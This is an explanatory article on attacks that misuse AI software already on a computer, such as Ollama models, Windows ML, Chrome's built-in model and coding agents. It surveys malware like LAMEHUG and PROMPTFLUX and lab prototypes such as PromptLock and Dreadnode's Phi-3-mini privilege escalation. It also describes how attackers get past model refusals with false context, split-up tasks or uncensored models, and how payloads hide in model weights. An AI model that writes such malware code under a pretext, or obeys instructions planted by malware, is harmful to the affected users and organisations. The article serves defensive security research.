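# Living-off-the-land attacks that use AI models and inference software already on a system

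## What living off the land means, and what an AI model adds

Living off the land (LOTL) means carrying out a computer intrusion with legitimate software already on the system instead of bringing in malware. Intruders have done this on Windows for years, using its command shells, installers and administration tools. They can also use the AI software that ordinary computers now carry, which includes language models small enough to run on a laptop, the programs that run them, and coding agents, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code for a developer.

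### Why security software misses it

PowerShell, the command shell and scripting language that comes with Windows, is the usual example, and the Center for Internet Security's *Living off the Land* lists it first among commonly abused files. Administrators use it to change settings, move files and run one job on many machines. An intruder who has tricked an employee with a phishing email can use the same unmodified program to look around the machine, fetch code from a server and make that code run after every reboot.

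Antivirus scanners compare each file on a machine with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. An intruder who works in PowerShell has added no such file, and a signature for PowerShell itself would raise an alarm every time an administrator used it. Allowlists, which name the programs that may run, don't help either, because the organisation needs PowerShell and so allows it. Microsoft also signs its Windows programs digitally. This digital signature proves that nobody has altered the file since Microsoft built it, and it tends to make security tools trust the file more. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) likewise explains that the activity blends into normal administration because the intruder introduces no foreign code. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Stokes and colleagues, 2021) adds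 that human operators and stealthy malware are the main users of the tactic, and that it may leave no new file on disk.

The best-known catalogue of such tools is LOLBAS, short for Living Off The Land Binaries, Scripts and Libraries. Its maintainers list a file only if Microsoft signed it and it can do something useful to an intruder beyond its advertised purpose, such as downloading a file or running someone else's code. They make an exception for ways around an allowlist. Most of the AI software that intruders might use does not qualify. Ollama, a popular program for running language models, does not come from Microsoft, and a model that summarises a stolen document is doing what it was built to do. *Survivalism* (2021), by Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, has a wider definition that fits better: any program with a recognised legitimate purpose that an attacker uses to do harm,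 directly or as one step towards it. The paper notes that the field has not agreed on a definition.

Barr-Smith and colleagues also collected 31.8 million samples of Windows malware, obtained records of behaviour for about half of them, and found that on average 9.41% used LOTL programs. The share was 26.26% among malware from advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced and often state-backed groups. These figures exclude intruders who type commands by hand. Security companies that count incidents instead of malware samples get much higher numbers. Bitdefender looked at 700,000 incidents and found the tactic in 84% of the high-severity ones, TechRound reported, and CrowdStrike put it at six in ten of its detections in 2023. Both companies sell products that detect such attacks and count only what those products record, so their percentages are rough. Like the academic survey, though,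 they indicate that serious intruders favour the tactic.

*Survivalism* describes an experiment on ten popular antivirus products. The researchers started a reverse shell from each of six Windows programs and recorded which products raised an alarm. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's, over which the attacker sends commands. The products caught 4 of the 60 combinations of program and product. The researchers told the vendors and repeated the attacks nine months later, when the products caught 25. When the researchers disguised the payload but left the Windows program's command line unchanged, 19 of those 25 attacks succeeded. Most of the new detections had apparently recognised the payload, not the misuse of the Windows program. Some vendors explained that stricter rules would flag legitimate administrators.

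Those were end-user antivirus products, tested in 2021 or earlier. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that records and assesses what processes do on each computer, gives defenders more evidence, and in 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published guidance on identifying the tactic. Intruders are still hard to tell from administrators, however, and this has helped states as well as criminals. PoshSpy, a tool of the Russian group APT29, was one of the first state uses that investigators detected. It relied on PowerShell and on Windows Management Instrumentation, the system's interface for remote administration. In 2022 the Russian group Sandworm used LOTL tactics on the industrial control equipment of a Ukrainian substation to trip its circuit breakers, and the power cut coincided with missile strikes (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, *Living Off the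 LLM*, 2025).

### The parts of an AI system on a computer

A local model is an AI model whose weights are stored and run on the user's or organisation's own machine. The weights are a large file of numbers set during training. They do nothing until an inference runtime, such as Ollama, llama.cpp or ONNX Runtime, loads them and computes the model's answers. People often use "model" to mean everything in a download, which can include more than weights. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, is a repository that may also hold configuration files and extra code.

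Many runtimes work as small servers. Other programs on the machine send them text through the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which leads back to the same computer, so the exchange never crosses the network. Ollama listens there by default and requires no login, according to *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026). The missing login does little harm as long as only programs on the same machine can connect, but it lets any program the user runs, including malware, use the model.

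A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. A chat template, a small script stored with the model, assembles that text from the standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers. Anyone who can change the template can therefore change what the model receives on every turn, without the user seeing any difference on the screen.

A model on its own only produces text. To make it act, a programmer writes an agent harness, a loop of ordinary code around the model. The harness sends the model its task and a list of tools, such as "read a file" or "run a command". The model replies with a tool call, which names one of the tools and gives the inputs for it. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) wrote such a harness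 as a short PowerShell or Python script around the model that Google builds into Chrome. Each reply had to contain a brief rationale, one action from a fixed list and the inputs for that action. The script carried out every action on the computer, with the rights of the user who had started it.

A coding agent is a finished product of this kind, with a harness that has tools for reading, editing and running code. Often only the harness is on the developer's machine, and it uses the developer's login to reach a model run by a provider such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

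### Where the attacker starts

An attacker can gain control of a computer's AI components in several ways, which differ most in how much access the attacker had at the start.

An attacker may already have a foothold, usually the ability to run code as an ordinary user, gained by phishing or with a stolen password. The AI software then helps only after the break-in, with searching the system, stealing credentials, keeping access and spreading, which are together known as post-exploitation. Four cases start this way. In the first, malware has the victim's Ollama model write its code. In the second, an intruder uses the AI libraries that come with Windows, and in the third, the model inside Chrome. In the fourth, an attack through Nx, a build tool for software developers, malware already running on developers' machines instructed the coding agents it found there. Researchers demonstrated the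 Ollama and Chrome cases in the laboratory, while the Nx attack happened in the wild.

Other attackers start without access and use the AI software itself to get in. They prepare a file or text that the victim's own software will load. This can be a planted instruction file, which a coding agent reads and follows as guidance for a folder, or a model file made to misuse the software that loads it.

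An attacker may also need only a network connection to the victim. If an owner has changed a model server's settings to make it listen beyond the loopback address, and has added no login, strangers can send it requests. Intruders take over inference servers this way, through the servers' own interfaces.

Which defenses help depends largely on where the attacker starts. Closing a port protects an exposed server but does nothing against malware on a laptop, because the malware reaches the model through the loopback address. Turning off an unused built-in model limits what an intruder with a foothold can do, but it has no effect on a coding agent that reads a poisoned folder.

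### Malware that calls a remote model

The first malware that investigators caught using a language model in live operations used a model running outside the victim's machine. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of emails that impersonated ministry officials and were sent from compromised accounts to executive government bodies. Attached was malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG (The Hacker News, 2025). CERT-UA attributed it with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-backed group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, attributes it to APT28 without that qualification.

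LAMEHUG posed as an image generator, or opened a decoy document, while it worked in the background. It sent a written request through Hugging Face's online interface to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba. The model returned Windows commands, and the malware ran them without any check. *From Prompt to Payload*, by the security company Splunk, describes how its researchers intercepted the replies and reconstructed the commands. Standard Windows utilities collected details of the machine and its network domain, and another copied documents into one folder. The malware then sent the collected data to the attackers' server. This was ordinary living off the land with Windows' own tools, except that a model supplied the command lines. The attackers benefited because those command lines did not appear in the malware file, where a scanner might have looked for them. A competent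 script writer could have written the same commands in advance.

This arrangement had two weak points. The first was the access token, which Hugging Face requires with each request and can revoke. Google thinks the attackers probably used stolen tokens. Fishbein found no report of a token inside the malware and points out that a free account needs no payment card, so the attackers could have registered new accounts as old tokens failed. The second was the network traffic. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on LAMEHUG calls requests to Hugging Face from such a program abnormal in most companies, and Splunk's detection rules include an alert for a script or command shell that looks up Hugging Face's address. That alert will be less useful in a company whose developers download models every day.

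PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in early June 2025, relied even more heavily on its model provider. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and it contained a fixed key for Google's Gemini models. One module was meant to periodically request code from Gemini that would help it evade antivirus software, and a variant was meant to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. Google found that the self-update function was switched off in the code and that the number of Gemini calls was limited. It judged the malware to be in development or testing, unable to compromise a victim's machine or network, and not in use in the wild. Google then disabled the attackers' assets, which it was unusually well placed to do because it was both the model's provider and the investigator.

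Fixed keys and prompts also help defenders find such malware. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. The researchers found more than 6,000 different AI keys in over 7,000 samples. Searching for embedded prompts as well led them to MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware of this type. MalTerminal depended on an interface to GPT-4 that OpenAI has since retired. PROMPTFLUX was designed to avoid that problem by requesting whichever version of the Gemini model was the latest.

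Fishbein tested 647 keys gathered from files on VirusTotal and found that about 99.5% no longer worked. This figure overstates the difficulty for attackers, because most of the files were Android apps in which developers had left their own keys, and many had been public for a long time. An attacker with a newly stolen key would have more time to use it, though the provider would still control the terms of access.

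In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders found a backdoor, which they named SesameOp, while investigating an intrusion that had lasted several months. It used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants, for command and control (C2), the channel through which an intruder sends orders to malware and receives results. The attackers left encrypted commands there as messages, and the backdoor fetched them, ran them on the victim's machine and posted back the encrypted results. Although SesameOp used an AI service, it was not AI malware, because it never ran a model and could have used a file-sharing site in the same way. Connecting to OpenAI presumably helped hide the traffic, since many companies have reason to allow connections to that address. OpenAI disabled the API key and account that it believed the attackers had used.

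People also use "living off AI" for intruders who query an organisation's cloud assistant. Someone who has taken over an employee's account can ask the assistant to search any mail, documents and chat that the employee can read. As in any LOTL attack, the tool is legitimate and already there, and it saves the intruder from searching several systems. But the assistant runs at a provider, which can log the questions, and an administrator can lock the stolen account. Stolen cloud keys raise a related problem. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Entro Security deliberately leaked working Amazon cloud keys in places such as GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. It describes bots that test exposed keys, check their permissions and try to call AI models with them. In that kind of abuse, the intruder often wants the use of the model itself, billed to someone else.

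### What a local model changes

Fleshman and Lucas point out that when an attacker uses a model on the victim's own disk, defenders have no API key to cancel, no provider watching for abuse and, once the model is on the machine, no traffic to block. An intruder could bring a model along, but that would mean moving several gigabytes onto the machine and probably starting an unfamiliar program there, and security software can notice both. Chrome already downloads a model of 2 to 4 gigabytes to ordinary desktops and runs it in a browser signed by Google.

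Coding agents fall somewhere in between. QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that Google has seen in real operations, used AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. When such a tool relies on a remote model, the provider can still see the requests. But they arrive under the victim's login, so they look like a customer's work, and the provider can't block them without cutting off the customer.

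An intruder with a foothold can already read every file that the user can read. A local AI model mainly reduces the work of finding the important ones and the risk of being detected. Ordinary Windows tools find files by name or by a string of characters, but someone still has to decide which of ten thousand documents matter. Without a model, the intruder must either sort through them slowly on the victim's machine or copy them out in bulk, and a large transfer may set off an alarm. A local model can do a first sorting on the machine, so only a small result has to leave the network. It can also write code on request, so the malware need not contain that code when it arrives.

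An intruder who relies on a local model gives up the choice of model that a remote service offers and, as Oesch and colleagues stress, has to take whatever is on the victim's machine. That may be a small model that makes frequent mistakes, or one whose safety training leads it to refuse the attacker's requests. Fleshman and Lucas regard the error rate of small models as the technique's main limit today, and expect it to fall because browser makers have their own reasons to improve these models. The activity also leaves traces on the machine, because the script that drives the model still has to start processes and open files. The technique doesn't work on a computer with no local model.

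## Malware that has the victim's Ollama model write its code

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote a script that uses whatever language model it finds on a victim's machine. They posted their paper as a preprint in October 2025, and IEEE Security and Privacy published it in 2026. They ran the script only in the laboratory. In their scenario, the attacker already has access to the machine and wants to avoid the Windows tools that defenders watch most closely.

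In 2023 the security company HYAS built a predecessor to the script, a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) called BlackMamba. Each time it ran, BlackMamba requested its main functions from OpenAI's remote service and executed the replies in memory. A company could stop it by blocking the connection to OpenAI, which the Oak Ridge script does not need.

### How the script works

The Python script first looks for anything it could use to run a model: graphics processors, Python installations, Ollama, llama.cpp, and models the user has already downloaded from Hugging Face. This search doesn't require administrator rights. If the script finds Ollama, it requests the list of installed models and picks the one highest in a ranking the researchers wrote in advance. In the demonstration, it picked a version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

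The Oak Ridge script contains only the name of each function and a description of what it should do, whereas an ordinary malicious script would contain the code itself. It sends these to Gemma with instructions about the programming language and reply format, then checks whether the reply is valid code. The script keeps each function that passes and runs them once it has them all.

The finished program finds and deletes files from a dataset being used to train a model. It also creates a startup service so that the deletion continues after every reboot. Gemma wrote the code for the search, the deletion and the service. Machines that hold training data are suitable targets for this method because they are more likely than office laptops to have Python, a graphics processor and a local model. If some files are missing, the dataset's owner might notice only that the trained model is somewhat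 worse.

Checking the syntax is a weak test because a function can be valid Python and still delete the wrong files, or none. The paper describes no step that checks what the code did.

The researchers call their work a preliminary proof of concept. They do not report how many times they ran the script, how many functions Gemma got right, how long it took, or any test against an antivirus or EDR product. They call the model Gemma 3 "4b" when discussing refusals and "6b" when describing the script. Those labels give a model's size in billions of parameters, so a reader can't tell whether both results came from the same model. The demonstration makes it plausible that a small local model can supply code for simple file operations, but how often that would work on a machine the attacker has never seen is still unknown.

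### What a scanner can still match

A signature for malware that destroys data might match the code that goes through folders and deletes what it finds. In the Oak Ridge file, that code doesn't exist until Gemma writes it, and Gemma may write it differently the next time. Polymorphic malware, which rewrites parts of itself as it spreads, has existed for a long time, but its authors had to write the rewriting engine and ship it with the malware.

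The file still contains the search for runtimes, the ranking of models, the descriptions of the functions and a text meant to overcome refusals. SentinelOne's researchers found MalTerminal by searching for embedded prompts, and a similar search could find this script. An attacker can reword the prompts, but each new wording has to be clear enough for a small model to follow. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has built a tool called CAIRN for such searches. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), CAIRN looks for embedded prompts, the addresses of AI providers and the code that manages a model's replies. It works from files' metadata, so analysts needn't download or run the malware.

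An attacker who only wants many variants of a program doesn't need the victim's model. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) considers someone who has a model write the variants offline, tests each one to avoid sending out broken code, and keeps those that work and differ enough from earlier samples. If the code is written on the victim's machine instead, the malicious part never has to pass a mail filter or a download scanner, but nobody has tested it. EDR software can record a new startup service and a run of deleted files no matter who wrote the code.

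### PromptLock and the prototype behind it

In late August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET (2025) listed seven samples from VirusTotal, some for Windows and some for Linux. The program contained prompts instead of finished attack scripts. It sent them through Ollama's interface to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and ran the Lua scripts the model returned. The scripts listed the machine's files, inspected some of them, copied out selected data and encrypted it.

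ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack and took it for a proof of concept or unfinished work, although Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* summarised the announcement as a discovery in the wild. Researchers at New York University's engineering school had built it as a laboratory prototype, and someone had uploaded a sample to VirusTotal. ESET learned this two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The school says the program will not function outside the laboratory. ESET added a correction on 3 September but kept its claim that PromptLock was the first known case, which is fair if "case" includes prototypes.

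*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, attacks them, and writes a ransom note. Each of these four phases consists of small tasks. In a coding task, the model writes a Lua script and the program runs it. The model then reads the log and judges whether the script worked. If it didn't, the program uses the model's comments in the next attempt. This is a better check than the one in the Oak Ridge script because it is based on the script's results.

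The researchers chose Lua because a program can carry its own Lua interpreter and run scripts on any operating system without saving them to disk. The whole file was about 10 megabytes. An earlier version that carried a Go compiler took about 90 megabytes for each operating system.

To test the prototype, the researchers prepared 30 sets of files, ten each for a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi that stood in for an industrial controller. Each set held 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. They used two sizes of OpenAI's model, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both models wrote scripts that found nearly all the files, but on average the smaller model identified only 63% of the sensitive ones and the larger 69%. On the controller, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers suspect is because a configuration file can be critical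 to a machine without looking private. The models also decided what to do with the files. They chose to copy them from the personal computer, encrypt them on the server and destroy them on the controller, except once, when the smaller model both copied and encrypted the server's files.

The larger model always implemented the encryption cipher correctly. The smaller model's encryption script ran successfully in eight runs, but it implemented the cipher correctly in only one of them. Most of its errors were small, such as reversing the order of bytes, and the attacker could write a decryption program that accounted for them. In rare cases the error would make the files unrecoverable, so the attacker could not restore them even if the victim paid.

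No two scripts in the experiment were identical, even when the prompts were the same. This is better evidence for varying code than anything in the Oak Ridge paper. There is much weaker evidence that such ransomware would also be hard to detect by its behaviour. Raz and colleagues recorded a run in an instrumented sandbox. Processor and disk activity stayed low, which they attribute to the model choosing a few valuable files instead of encrypting a whole disk. But that run encrypted only nine files, and the system calls the researchers plotted did not include the writes that changed them, so these measurements can't establish that security software would miss the encryption.

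A full run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The researchers estimated that this would cost $0.70 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5, but the figure is only for comparison. They avoided commercial models because they expected providers to block the requests and suspend the account. An open model has no fee per request, but someone has to supply the hardware. The researchers used a server with 500 gigabytes of memory and two graphics cards of 45 gigabytes each.

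### Whether PromptLock lives off the land

That server was separate from the machines under attack. According to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, the program contained a fixed address for an Ollama server and two more for receiving stolen files and scripts. To see it work, Splunk's researchers had to set up their own Ollama server and redirect the program to it. Their virtual machine had 16 gigabytes of memory and eight processor cores, and the 13-gigabyte model answered so slowly that requests timed out, so they extracted the prompts and submitted them by hand. One of the resulting scripts encrypted files after minor corrections.

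PromptLock, as built, does not live off the land, because it brings its own interpreter and its model runs on a machine that the attacker controls. Its structure is close to LAMEHUG's, with a private server in place of Hugging Face. ESET's statement that the malware uses the model "locally" is easy to misread. The model ran in the laboratory, and the victim's machine only received the scripts.

The same program would be a LOTL attack, though, if the address led to the victim's own Ollama and a suitable model were there. It would then no longer need an outgoing connection to a model server. Raz and colleagues expect that future malware could look for models on the machine it has infected. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) argues that the two gpt-oss models are unrealistic for post-exploitation because they need server-class hardware. That is right for the larger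 model, for which Splunk lists an 80-gigabyte data-centre card. It is too strict for the smaller one, for which Splunk lists a 16-gigabyte consumer card. Splunk considers it infeasible for malware to download a model of that size and more practical to use one already in place. It adds that models under 2 gigabytes may be able to write usable attack code, but neither Splunk nor the New York group tested one that small.

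### Do refusals protect a machine?

Oesch and colleagues sort computers into four tiers by the models installed on them:

1. With no local model, a machine is immune to this technique.
2. With a strongly aligned model, one whose safety training makes it refuse harmful requests reliably, an attacker needs a sophisticated way around the refusals, and some requests may fail regardless.
3. With a weakly aligned model, a simple pretext is enough.
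4. With an uncensored model, which someone has retrained to remove its refusals, the attacker can just request the malicious code.

People install uncensored models for legitimate reasons, such as writing fiction. The Oak Ridge researchers advise organisations to treat these models as a security risk, much like an administration tool that lets an intruder do more, and to count a model's reliable refusals as a security feature.

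Their own test gives this some support. Gemma wrote a function that lists files but refused an openly malicious request for exploit code. It complied after the researchers added a false context, though they do not report whether the exploit code worked. They also expect that wording that overcomes one model's refusals may fail on another, which is plausible, but they show no trials on a second model. If they are right, an attacker who can't know which model is on the victim's machine has to prepare for several or include ordinary fallback code, which would again give scanners something to match.

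The Oak Ridge attack hardly needed a model that would break its rules, because administrators search for files, delete them and create startup services every day. The researchers found that models seldom refused requests for such low-level tasks, and Gemma wrote the startup service when asked. Each request also went to the model without the earlier ones, so the model never received the whole plan. Stronger safety training would probably not have changed much, because no single request looked harmful.

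The New York experiment allows a firmer test because its researchers recorded refusals. They worded each task as a legitimate request that left out the overall plan, and used no special technique to overcome refusals. Most refusals came when the model had to write code to open the sensitive files and print their contents. The table gives the share of runs in which that step succeeded, then the share in which the attack succeeded.

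| Machine and attack | Reading the files, larger model | Reading the files, smaller model | Attack, larger model | Attack, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, copying files out | 20% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Company server, encrypting files | 10% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Industrial controller, destroying files | 40% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The larger model refused far more often, but attacks using it were still more successful on all three machines. The refusals came when the program asked for code to read the files, a step the attack did not need. The program already had a list of file names and could encrypt or destroy the files without reading them. In the sandbox run, the larger model refused to write code that would read the files, on the ground that this would expose private data, and shortly afterwards wrote the code that encrypted them. The attacker lost some time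 to repeated requests and got a ransom note without personal details. Perhaps the model's safety training had covered the theft of personal data more thoroughly than the overwriting of files, though the paper does not test this.

Refusals probably hinder malware that depends on the victim's model more than malware that calls remote ones. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes VOLTA-AUTODOXER, a program that steals personal data and has a remote model estimate what the victim's valuables are worth. If the first model refuses, the malware sends the request to a second and then a third. An intruder on a laptop with one installed model has no other model to try. On a machine with several, however, the intruder can choose the most permissive, so one uncensored model would put the machine in the fourth tier even if the others refuse. The Oak Ridge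 script ranks models by capability, but an attacker could instead rank them by how rarely they refuse.

Refusals are therefore useful to an organisation, but they are a poor defence to rely on. The Oak Ridge researchers also propose filtering and logging the inputs and outputs of local models.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

The closest that real malware has come to the Oak Ridge technique is a component of the SANDWORM_MODE worm that its developers had switched off. The security company Socket described the worm in February 2026. It spread through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install software packages, using package names that resembled those of popular ones. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their own packages. It also tampered with the coding assistants it found. Sonatype's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes the switched-off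 component, which was designed to call an Ollama instance on the infected machine and have it rewrite portions of the worm.

The worm's rewriting function would have put the victim's own model to work for the attacker in a real attack. But Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, found the function disabled in the samples, and SC Media reported Socket's view that the worm's developers were probably still testing it. It is doubtful that the function would have helped them avoid detection. Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication because they contained a large, heavily disguised payload that decrypted and ran itself, and because one author had published several look-alike packages in a short time. Rewriting parts of the code would have left most of those signs in place.

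Detecting the search for a local model is harder. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes the company's attempt to write detection rules for 14 of the worm's behaviours. Nine gave a usable signal, but only two were reliable enough to show customers as alerts. The engineers gave up on detecting the worm's checks for AI services on the machine because ordinary developer tools make the same checks. The first phase of the Oak Ridge script would presumably be just as hard to distinguish from normal activity on a developer's machine.

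Other malware that relies on a language model to choose its actions has used models from remote providers. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco Talos analysed in 2026, asks four commercial models whether to steal data, inject code or make itself persistent, and does whichever gets the most votes. The copy that Talos examined had placeholder keys, so the researchers never saw it run against a live target, according to Help Net Security. VOLTA-AUTODOXER uses Anthropic's Claude by default. No public report up to December 2026 confirms an attack in which malware used a model the victim had installed locally.

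Part of the explanation may be that attackers have had little reason to use a victim's model. As Fishbein points out, the most capable commercial models can write working exploit code, and an attacker who calls one knows in advance which model will answer. An attacker who relies on the victim's Ollama doesn't know this, and the machine may be too slow to answer before the request times out.

Investigators might also miss such an attack, since no provider would have a record of it. Still, the malware has to contain its prompts and the code that contacts the model. Researchers found that code in SANDWORM_MODE even though it was switched off, so a complete absence of samples probably means the technique is rare.

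## Windows' built-in AI libraries as tools for an intruder

The Oak Ridge script works only where somebody has installed a runtime such as Ollama. Windows now has its own runtime, so an intruder may find one on computers whose owners never chose to run an AI model. Two laboratory demonstrations explored how an intruder could use it. In one, by the security company Dreadnode, a small model directed an attack on the computer it was running on. In the other, a researcher who goes by hxr1 hid malicious code in a model file.

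### What Windows supplies

ONNX is an open file format for machine-learning models. ONNX Runtime is Microsoft's library for running such files, and Windows ML is the copy that the Windows team maintains. Microsoft announced the general release of Windows ML in September 2025 (*Windows ML is generally available*) and says that an application can bring its own copy or share a system-wide one, which Windows Update keeps current. On a computer with the shared copy, malware can load the same Microsoft-signed library as legitimate applications instead of bringing an unfamiliar runtime.

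A model's speed depends on execution providers, add-ons that adapt its calculations to particular hardware, such as a graphics card or a neural processing unit (NPU, a chip designed for neural networks). Microsoft's *Windows Execution Provider components* (2026) describes these add-ons as parts of Copilot+ PCs, a class of newer computers with an NPU. According to the developer documentation, they are available more widely, and in Microsoft's announcement an Nvidia vice president said Nvidia's provider reaches over 100 million Windows devices.

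Windows ML is a runtime and contains no language model, but on Copilot+ PCs Windows also offers Phi Silica, which Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* describes as the company's most powerful local language model tuned for an NPU. If the model isn't already on the disk, an application can request the download. The table lists the requirements from Microsoft's 2026 documentation.

| Component | Machines | What an application needs |
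|---|---|---|
| Windows ML on the ordinary processor | Windows PCs and Windows Server, with any hardware | The shared library or its own copy, and a model in ONNX format |
| Windows ML with an added execution provider | Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, with a suitable device and driver | The same, plus a download of the provider |
| Phi Silica | Copilot+ PCs with Windows 11 build 26100 or later, outside China | Package identity, a declared permission and an unlock token from Microsoft |

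An application has package identity when Windows recognises it as an installed package rather than a loose program file. Microsoft warns developers that an application may get an access error if it lacks this identity or hasn't declared that it uses the system's AI models. It also notes that self-contained applications, which carry their own copy of the supporting software, can't run from anywhere under C:\Users, where downloaded programs usually end up. According to a Microsoft tutorial, developers have to request the unlock token from the company by filling in a form.

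A malicious script therefore can't simply prompt Phi Silica, as it could Ollama, unless it bypasses these checks. Phi Silica also filters harmful text, but Microsoft lets each application's developer set the severity levels, so the filter does little to stop a malicious developer.

Windows also has an AI function that, according to Microsoft, turns images and PDFs into searchable text. An intruder looking for passport scans or photographed contracts might find it more useful than a language model.

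### Dreadnode's malware without a command server

Malware usually contacts its command-and-control (C2) server at regular intervals to fetch orders. Defenders look for this traffic, known as beaconing, and repeated calls to a remote language model can resemble it. *LOLMIL: Living Off the Land Models and Inference Libraries*, a 2025 post from Dreadnode, considers whether malware could avoid both kinds of traffic, which would require the victim's computer to have a language model and be able to run it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, summarises the experiment and quotes the post's author.

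The author wrote the prototype in C++ and used ONNX Runtime to run Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft. The model's task was local privilege escalation, turning an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. It had to find a misconfigured Windows service (a background program) with administrator rights and abuse it to create a file called proof.txt at the top of the C: drive. Windows normally stops ordinary users from creating files there, so the file would show that the attack had worked.

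The prompt described Phi-3-mini as an agent that writes and runs Lua scripts, and told it to work slowly, a few lines at a time. The program ran each script and returned the result to the model, which then wrote the next one. The four commercial models that CLOSEDQUORUM polls can only vote on a fixed list of actions. This leaves less room for mistakes, but the malware has to contain code for every action on the list, and a scanner can look for that code.

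The author wrote functions that let Phi-3-mini explore Windows and look for weaknesses, and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revise the prompt repeatedly until the small model did better. A much stronger model therefore helped prepare the malware, although the finished program didn't need it.

The prototype worked, after what Clark calls "some handholding". Clark concluded that malware with no outside infrastructure is "not only possible but fairly straightforward to implement". The evidence that it is possible is stronger than the evidence that it is straightforward. Clark gives no number of attempts or success rate, and it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the functions Clark supplied. Penetration testers have also long had ordinary scripts that check Windows services for known configuration faults, and these give the same answer every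 time. A model would be more useful against a fault that nobody had anticipated, but Clark describes no test of that.

#### What the attacker gives up

A local model can replace the orders that malware receives through C2, but not the channel for sending back results. The Dreadnode prototype's task was to create a file on the victim's disk, so nothing needed to leave the machine. An intruder who wants documents or passwords still has to send them out over a connection that defenders can watch. CLOSEDQUORUM, which is meant to target credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, needs no dedicated server run by the attacker, according to Help Net Security. But the sample contained a dummy webhook address (a web address to which a program can post data), presumably a placeholder for the destination of stolen data.

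Malware that only destroys files wouldn't need an outgoing connection, but without one its operator couldn't correct it. If the model misread an error message or targeted the wrong service, nobody outside could redirect it, and the attacker might never learn why it failed. With conventional C2, a person can look at the result and try something else. An attacker might accept this loss of control on a network with no internet connection, where conventional C2 is difficult anyway.

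#### Whether everything was already on the machine

The prototype's write-up limits the technique to high-end workstations, such as its author's gaming desktop, and Copilot+ PCs. A gaming desktop can run Phi-3-mini, but Windows doesn't supply a language model for it, so the intruder has to bring one of several gigabytes unless the owner has already downloaded one. A Copilot+ PC can have Phi Silica, but to use it an intruder would have to satisfy or defeat Microsoft's access checks, and might have to rework the experiment's prompt, which was tuned for Phi-3-mini.

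An intruder who brought Phi-3-mini to a Copilot+ PC would avoid the checks but lose the main advantage of using a model already there. Phi-3-mini might also run more slowly than Phi Silica, since Microsoft says no other version of Phi is as well optimised for these machines. Dreadnode's experiment therefore supports the idea that a small model can direct an attack through ONNX Runtime, but it is weaker evidence that an intruder could do so using only what Windows provides.

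The number of suitable machines may grow. In its sample code for Phi Silica, Microsoft refers users without a Copilot+ PC to Foundry Local, its software for running models on any Windows computer. On a machine with Foundry Local installed, an intruder is in much the same position as in the Ollama demonstration. Fleshman and Lucas add that Microsoft's Edge browser is getting built-in AI functions, with Phi-4-mini as the default model.

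### hxr1's payload inside a model file

hxr1's technique stores malicious code, called a payload, in a model file and doesn't depend on the model's answers. According to daily.dev's *Windows native AI suite vulnerable to living off the land attacks*, the payload can go in the file's metadata, the model's components or its weights, and attackers could distribute the file through phishing emails or public model-sharing sites.

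An ONNX file's metadata describes the model, with fields such as its name, version and developer's notes. An attacker can encode a program as text and store it in one of these fields, and the model will still work because its calculations don't use them. This is probably the easiest place to hide something and the easiest to check, since a description hundreds of thousands of characters long is unusual.

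An ONNX file describes a model's calculation as a graph, which lists operations, their settings and the connections between them. An attacker could, for example, put a payload in a block of numbers that no operation uses, or spread it over the settings of several operations. A tool that understands the format could find the unused block by following the connections, which a scanner that treats the file as a string of bytes cannot do.

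A model's weights are the best place to hide a payload. Many models store each weight as a 32-bit number, with 23 of the bits holding its fraction. Replacing the lowest 8 of those 23 bits with a byte of the payload changes the weight by at most about 0.003%, which should make almost no difference to the model's answers. A model with a million weights, about 4 megabytes in size, can hide 1 megabyte this way. Scanners that search for a known sequence of bytes won't find the payload, because three other bytes separate each of its bytes from the next. Models compressed to 4 or 8 bits per weight have much less room.

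#### Why reading the file doesn't run the payload

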